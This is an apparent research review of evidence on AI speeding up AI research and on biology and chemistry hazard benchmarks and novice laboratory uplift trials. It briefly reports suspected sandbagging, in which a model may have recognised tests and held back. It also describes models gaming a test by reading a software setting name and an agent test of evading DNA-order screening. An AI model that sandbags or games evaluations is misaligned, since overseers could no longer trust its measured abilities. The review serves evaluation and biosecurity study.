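Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed AI-written ones a median of 8.1 percentage points less often, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request. A laboratory that reviews less can move faster for a while, but part of the speed-up comes from skipping checks that may have been useful.

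### Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is crossed if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Speedups from other causes, such as hiring more researchers or buying more chips, don't count. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold and wasn't close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. In September it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 and again found no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

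Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November about Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. METR had just published its study of the company, based on internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, also puts the figure at about two and adds that many uncertainties remain.

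Mowshowitz argues that, after METR's report, Anthropic can't confidently claim to be below the threshold. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

Mowshowitz seems right about the confidence, because an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2. METR looked at about three months, which is a short time for establishing that an acceleration is sustained. Globaia also describes METR's finding as applying to progress on well-specified tasks, and progress on everything else could be slower.

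### Can the acceleration feed itself?

Doubling the pace of research once is very different from a process in which each model speeds up the next by more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when the second would happen. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They also use algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If the number of staff and the supply of chips stay fixed, progress speeds itself up when

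*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Research effort here includes the contribution of AI.
- *c* is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. It is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.

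With these values, *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point would have to make research at least about 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Nobody has measured *e* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity quadrupled between the two models, as the survey of Anthropic's staff would suggest, it rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

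This result depends heavily on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold growth for the whole training process. If that estimate is right and the other values stay the same, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. However, research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% average could also hide a recent rise. The calculation therefore helps show which numbers matter, but it is weak evidence that progress isn't yet self-reinforcing.

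A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop. AI is likely to help most with improvements that a program can easily check, and some of these have little room for further gains. If a calculation already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, better code can make it at most twice as fast. Progress may speed up and then slow down until AI becomes good at the remaining problems. Progress might also keep accelerating on algorithms and other easily checked tasks without accelerating as much in abilities that matter to the wider economy.

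The current speed of progress doesn't show whether this kind of feedback exists. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a separate model to show that improvements can start to amplify each other before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification.

### What would separate the two views

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. The case that a milder acceleration has already begun rests mainly on METR's estimate and on how much the laboratories now rely on agents. OpenAI probably would not give agents so much scarce computing power if they contributed little.

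Naam found that the length of tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew slowly, which supports a more sceptical reading. Agents could be doing a huge number of fairly short jobs while people still do the slow parts of research, and OpenAI's own figures on human intervention are consistent with this. But Naam's data don't rule out a modest acceleration, since automating many short jobs can save a lot of time.

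The most useful measurement would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside a laboratory, alongside the growth of its staff and computing power. If efficiency had been tripling each year and then began to grow ninefold each year, the laboratory would be making two years of progress in one. AI would be the most likely explanation if staff and computing power were still growing at their old rates. If efficiency still only tripled while agents wrote nearly all the code, the sceptics would have a strong case. Outsiders can't currently make this comparison well, because estimates of the computing power used to train models are uncertain after 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on running AI for their own research.

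A randomised trial could measure the effect of better models more directly. A laboratory could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, give every team the same number of chips, and compare how much each team improved efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little, more AI labour would probably add little too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. This access could let them collect this kind of evidence.

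## How do AI systems score on tests of hazardous biology and chemistry?

Comparing AI systems with people is easier in biology than in AI research, because evaluators can give a model and a virologist the same questions. The leading models now do much better than the experts on most of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on a virology test where specialists average about 22%. But the tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and making a weapon also takes practical skill, materials and time. There is much less public evidence on chemistry.

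### What the tests sample

Factual knowledge is the easiest thing to test, but evaluators no longer learn much from testing it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers models from November 2022 to April 2025, found that several models matched or outperformed experts on the biology parts of widely used knowledge tests. Evaluators have since moved to harder material.

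A lot of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which experts pick up by practice and seldom write down. A textbook explains how to grow cells, but it may not explain why a particular batch died. OpenAI thinks learning such skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. In most of its tests for this risk, the model reads a description of an experiment that has gone wrong and has to find the mistake.

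Some tests cover experimental design. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model can't look up unpublished results, but 21 is a small sample.

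Other tests are agentic tasks in which the model must use biological software, for example to predict a protein's shape or analyse genetic data.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods that could be used for medicine or misused. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

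SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts for comparison. They averaged 22.1%, and an expert who outscored 78% of the others got 30.8%. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of a test's questions, so the human scores don't all cover the same material.

All-or-nothing marking explains much of why the experts averaged only 22%. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. With 91% accuracy on each statement, that chance rises to about 62%. The models are clearly better than the experts at this test, but their advantage on any single judgement is probably smaller than the gap between 22% and 61%.

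By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was scoring twice as high as expert virologists on the questions without images. A year later, GPT-5.5 reached 52% on the full test and became the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who had taken it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all. GPT-6 Astra reached 57.8% in September 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 close to it at the top of the chart.

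A model can sometimes find the right answer without the relevant knowledge, for instance because the true statements are written in a different style from the false ones. SecureBio therefore made VCT-v2, an updated version that is more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores were also almost identical. This suggests that shortcuts did not account for much of the models' original scores.

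### SecureBio's other tests

SecureBio has built three more knowledge tests and keeps them private, which makes it less likely that the questions are in a model's training data. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. The model writes its own answers to these questions, and the marking scheme lists points that an answer must include and errors that it must avoid.

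| Test | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% | about 61% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% | slightly higher |
| MBCT | 56.2% | about 60% | no figure in OpenAI's card | lower |
| WCB | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% | lower |

The words in the last column compare GPT-6.2 Astra with earlier models. Only the VCT scores rise steadily. On WCB, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than both of its successors. Some of this variation may have little to do with ability. The WCB figure for GPT-5.5 in the table comes from a version that SecureBio tested before release, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The gap between these two scores for nominally the same model is as large as the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

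Comparisons with human experts on the rarest knowledge are also unreliable. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on WCB except one, who had answered only two questions, both in their own field.

ReproBAIT tests whether an AI agent can rebuild a biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. A score of 100% means that the rebuilt tool matched the original's published performance. On the same six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 69% and a safeguards-off version of GPT-6 Astra averaged 83%. A safeguards-off GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so at least one of its tools worked better than the original. This ability matters for misuse because specialised tools can do some biological design work that a chatbot can't. Somebody would still have to make and test anything designed with a rebuilt tool.

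### How evaluators count refusals

Models refuse to answer many hazardous questions, and evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered correctly. SecureBio reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which exclude refused questions. OpenAI instead counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 20 of them and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly. Its raw score is 48%. SecureBio's method excludes the refusals and gives 60% (48 out of 80), while OpenAI's counts them as correct and gives 68% (48 plus 20, out of 100). None of these scores measures how much help an ordinary user would get, because evaluators usually switch off some or all safeguards for these tests.

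The choice can determine whether a model passes a threshold. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology and chemistry as the ability to give meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. It ran four tests to find out whether GPT-6 Astra could do this.

| OpenAI's test | Questions | Expert level used as threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
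| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab methods) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab methods) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For the tacit knowledge test, the threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. For the other tests, it is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of the group. GPT-6 Astra's raw score on the tacit knowledge test works out to 38 correct answers out of 60, which is below the threshold. The adjusted score also counts 16 refusals or partial answers as correct, which puts it well above the threshold. If OpenAI had left those 16 questions out, as SecureBio does, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%.

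Corrected scores, which leave out refused questions, can mislead because models don't refuse at random. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on HPCT, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been the easier ones. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task and then solved part or all of it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how a model may refuse a question one day and answer it another. Corrected scores are trustworthy when a model refuses very few questions, but they become close to meaningless when it refuses most of the test.

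ProtocolQA is the exception among the four tests. Even with the refusals added, GPT-6 Astra scored below the best experts at finding glaring errors in common published methods. Having to write its own answers doesn't seem to explain the lower score, because the model also does so in TroubleshootingBench, where it beat the experts comfortably. The 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA may have been more familiar with the methods being tested. On this evidence, models do not yet beat experts at every kind of laboratory troubleshooting.

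### Three readings of GPT-6.2 Astra

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for biology and chemistry, the same as GPT-6 Astra. But the tests behind the rating give different estimates of how much the new model has improved.

OpenAI's own tests show little change. According to Mowshowitz's summary in thezvi, scores on the novice-level tests fell slightly. Scores rose slightly overall on the tests for the Critical threshold, which covers helping experts create a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering process without people. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found both gains and losses. On its test of whether an agent can get past companies' checks on synthetic DNA orders, GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off scored 69.8%, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Sequitur Research,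 also an outside evaluator, found large improvements.

Sequitur's test required the model to carry out several weeks' worth of laboratory work in a simulation, rather than answer a set of questions. The model planned changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, operated the instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data. It received no further guidance once a run had started.

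Small gains in reliability can greatly increase the chance of finishing such a long task. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish about 22% of projects, while one that does so 99% of the time would finish about 61%. On a question-and-answer test, the same improvement would be a gain of two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for random variation. Sequitur may have scored its simulation differently, but any test that rewards finishing a long task will magnify small improvements in this way.

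Models may also have little room left to improve on some of OpenAI's tests. The company said in September that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench might be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. If the questions that models still get wrong are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, a better model won't score any higher.

OpenAI's way of counting refusals could even lower the score without any change in ability. In the invented example above, the model got 60% of the questions it attempted right, and its adjusted score was 68%. A new model with the same knowledge that refused nothing would get 60 out of 100 right, and its adjusted score would be only 60%. Refusals may have changed between the two Astra models, because SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused on the group's DNA-screening test, though OpenAI then corrected this. A change in refusals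 could explain the lower score only if refusals also fell on OpenAI's own tests, which SecureBio's finding does not establish.

OpenAI's Critical-level tests measure how well a model can predict the results of experiments. One test uses the shells of harmless viruses that researchers use to deliver gene therapy. The model gets 5,000 examples with measurements of how well each shell packages its contents, and has to rank 1,100 more. GPT-6 Astra's ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real one, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A simple method based on a freely available protein model gets 0.288, and OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.600. A model could become much better at running a laboratory without improving at this kind of prediction.

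The thresholds are partly guesswork. OpenAI introduced three new Critical-level tests with GPT-6 Astra. It used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set their thresholds, and says that setting them was difficult. It also dropped two older tests. In one, a model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without being told that only one does. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was only one from the name of a setting in the test software.

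The most plausible reading is that GPT-6.2 Astra knows about as much biology as GPT-6 Astra but is better at completing long tasks. OpenAI's general science results fit this reading. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports that the model scored 9 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of scientific work in a terminal. SecureBio's DNA-screening test fits less well, since it also involves acting over several steps and the score didn't rise. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The scores alone can't rule this out, but differences in test design could produce a similar pattern.

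It's also unclear how worrying Sequitur's result is. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what score would indicate a concerning level of help, and the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a novice wouldn't have. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to seek ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts. Turner quotes them as concluding that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This suggests that the model is better at carrying out a plan than at inventing a dangerous one, although two people using minimal prompts can't establish the limit of its abilities.

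### Chemistry has far fewer tests

OpenAI has a single category for biological and chemical threats. The ten tests it lists in this category for GPT-6 Astra, including two it was retiring, are all about biology. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category. When it rates a model High in this category, it therefore mostly infers the chemical part of the rating from biology.

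It's reasonable to put biology first, because a virus can spread from person to person and a chemical can't, but virology scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do at chemistry. Making a chemical weapon takes different skills, and more material because a chemical doesn't multiply by itself. Controls on ingredients may therefore be a bigger obstacle than missing knowledge. A model that is excellent at explaining why a virus culture failed might be better or worse at chemistry.

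Outside evaluators provide little of the missing evidence on chemistry. SecureBio's tests cover biology. UK AISI examined GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, but its findings in the model's system card cover subjects such as how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz's summary of UK AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is about cyber attacks. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that includes chemistry, to study whether models can hide their abilities. The model answered 84.8% of the 400 questions correctly, but OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for chemistry.

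According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab aims to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Even in biology, developers don't always describe their tests well enough for outsiders to judge them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports on several models against a list of what readers need to know. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of the 19 relevant criteria for any test, including those it met only partly. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Developers also sometimes reported results from the same test differently. These reports are from 2025, and OpenAI's recent system cards give much more detail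 on biology. There are hardly any results for chemistry.

### What the tests leave out

Someone who can answer every question in VCT may still be unable to grow a virus. They would also need equipment, materials, enough practice to handle samples without ruining them, and probably money and other people they could trust. Written tests measure none of this. Turner's review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is largely about the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

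Evaluators reply that they have tested some of the models' instructions in a real laboratory. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, says his team validated AI-written protocols this way. This is good evidence that the models' answers aren't just plausible text that satisfies a marking scheme, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow them. A trained scientist fills in what a protocol leaves out, often without noticing, while a beginner may not know anything is missing.

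Evaluators also design some questions to test hands-on skill. TroubleshootingBench is based on procedures that experts had used themselves. The experts had to change several steps of any published procedure, so a model can't succeed just by recalling a paper. But each question includes an expert's description of what went wrong. A beginner in a laboratory would first have to notice the relevant detail, and might describe an irrelevant one to the model instead.

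Newer tests use less polished data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests based on the polished images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench also uses real, noisy data sets, and has 99 questions with independently verifiable answers.

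Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the 76 BioMysteryBench problems that at least one human expert had solved, and 29.6% of the 23 that no expert had solved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that on the harder problems it usually succeeded in only one or two of five attempts. Those successes earn credit on a test with an answer key, but a user without one would have to work out which of five different answers was right, and each wrong choice could waste weeks in a laboratory.

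SecureBio's experts noticed similar limits when they worked with the models directly. They judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave even experts meaningful help with tasks that could be misused, but that people still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgement. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 misread a scientific paper and kept defending its reading until an expert pointed out the mistake, which a novice would probably have believed.

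The tests still have some use. When models scored far below experts, that was a good reason to think they couldn't guide anyone through difficult laboratory work. The results no longer provide that reassurance, but a high score doesn't prove that a model can give such guidance. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by Hindustan Times, that it was still unclear whether better benchmark results meant that novices could do more with a model than with the internet alone. Only trials with human participants can measure that directly.

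## Do AI systems help people do hazardous laboratory work?

AI systems clearly help untrained people write laboratory plans, but there is much less evidence that they help them carry out those plans. In the only large laboratory trial published, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed a set of tasks resembling the production of a virus, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out either no effect or a near-tripling of the success rate. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of a 2026 model, or one with trained scientists.

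### How researchers set up an uplift study

Most studies recruit novices, because a model could give many people an ability that only specialists have now. Researchers assign participants at random to work with AI or with only the internet. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in talent and motivation, so the model is the most likely explanation for a big difference in results.

If the comparison group had no internet access, the measured benefit of the model would include help that a search engine could have provided. The organisers also have to block this group's access to chatbots and to AI summaries in search results.

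Some studies end with a written plan, which experts or another AI model grade. These studies take only hours, and the plan can involve a dangerous agent because nobody carries it out. In laboratory studies, participants do harmless proxy tasks with real cells and instruments for days or weeks, and the organisers measure what the participants produce.

Someone who produces a good written plan may still be unable to follow it without ruining a sample. They may not even understand the plan, since they can copy nearly all of it from the model.

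### What AI adds to written plans

The first studies found little evidence that models helped. In early 2024 RAND, an American think tank, had 36 people plan a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and found minimal differences between the plans. The participants used public models, which often refused to help. OpenAI ran a study at about the same time with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 that refused less. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

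In December 2025, UK AISI reported a much larger effect, from the study that Musheno cites. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. A protocol counted as feasible if it scored at least 5 out of 10 on a marking scheme, which meant that no essential part was missing.

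Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if very few people with the internet alone had succeeded. If half of them had, 82% of the AI group would have succeeded, only 1.6 times the rate. AISI gives neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so readers can't tell how large the gain was. It did have selected protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the marking scheme.

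Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

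The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from only about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The gain is large as a ratio but moderate in absolute terms, at about 12 percentage points. Dividing the rounded rates gives a ratio of 3.4 rather than the published 4.16, which probably comes from a statistical model.

The models often did better alone than the novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Some of this gap may come from differences between the models. But if a novice at a computer can answer wrongly even after a model gives the correct answer, the model's score is a poor guide to what that person could do in a laboratory.

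Anthropic's early trials with novices also used written plans. In 2025 the company reported that access to a model somewhat improved novices' plans for a biological weapon, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

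Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and make as many attempts at each task as they liked. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find out how to do the work, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The comparison group could use search engines, textbooks, videos and old forum posts, but couldn't ask anyone for help. The AI group could use the same sources plus any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, and the staff who assessed the samples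 didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. For safety, the organisers kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so participants practised separate skills without using the product of one task in the next or carrying out a whole project.

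The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The AI group managed this in 4 of 77 cases (5.2%) and the internet group in 5 of 76 (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty starts with the ratio of the success rates:

ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The natural logarithm of this ratio is about −0.24, and its standard error is

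√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −1.51 to 1.04, or from 0.22 to 2.83 when converted back into ratios. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62. Both intervals are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, having no effect, or making it more than two and a half times as high.

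Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, whose denominators are the numbers of people who succeeded in each group. The 144 people who failed hardly narrow the interval. If one more person had succeeded in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

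The trial is more informative when its result is measured in percentage points. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher, so these models probably would not have helped more than about 7 extra novices in 100 complete the core tasks under these conditions.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. That would have meant about 21 successes with AI instead of 4, so they clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. But their forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still inside the interval. The trial therefore leaves open how much AI multiplies a novice's small chance of success.

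### Results on the separate tasks

More people succeeded at some of the individual tasks, so those comparisons are more precise. The percentages below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
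| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which could detect only a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding with AI and 40 of 64 without. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who stay to the end of a study aren't a random sample of those who started it.

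Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal ability. The model estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. The team chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it deserves less confidence than the planned comparison. The estimate also applies to a single task, not to the chance of finishing a whole project.

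People in the AI group generally got further before they stopped. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA. These 21 results aren't independent evidence, because people could reach many of the steps only by completing earlier ones. Still, they suggest that AI helped novices get started and make progress, even though hardly any of them finished.

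### Was the problem practical skill or bad advice?

Laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't teach, which may explain the low success rates. Michael Imperiale, a virologist, stressed to Hindustan Times the gap between knowing how to make a virus and getting one to grow. Part of the skill is working out why a delicate experiment failed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts.

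Participants' behavior and opinions in the trial fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells or careful handling look like. Over time, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Participants who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

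A smaller study also found no clear benefit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. They tried to get common bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, some with an AI model and some without. The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a study of ten people could have detected only a very large effect.

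The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a scientist behind the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants struggled most with assembling DNA, which first required choosing the right pieces on a computer. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

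In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reanalysed this task using the participants' notebooks and conversations. They found that many participants had requested the right materials together with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Because only 12 people then succeeded, hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle.

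In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% success rate based on the original count of 56.

This is strong evidence that bad plans, often based on bad advice, caused many of the failures. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, so a lack of practical skill was also a serious obstacle. If better models had given all 60 people a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate may be too high, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice were probably more capable than the rest.

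Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect trials with newer models could find more uplift. This seems likely for tasks where the main difficulty is choosing what to do. It's less clear for virus production and other tasks where a beginner can ruin a sample without noticing, since a model can only correct a mistake that somebody describes or photographs. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

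Some of the skills may also be easier to learn than experts thought. Specialists traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the organisers had expected novices to find cell culture difficult, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or AI.

Other evidence that the barrier is eroding is hard to assess. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for novices with or without a model. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more determined. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including AISI's, as very small, short or both.

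The OhmyNews column *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026) describes smart glasses that film a laboratory worker's hands and warn of mistakes. It claims that within a week, complete beginners wearing the glasses produced data that one of the system's developers couldn't tell from an experienced researcher's. The column mentions no comparison group. Such glasses could still address a weakness of chatbots, because beginners wouldn't have to notice a mistake before getting help.

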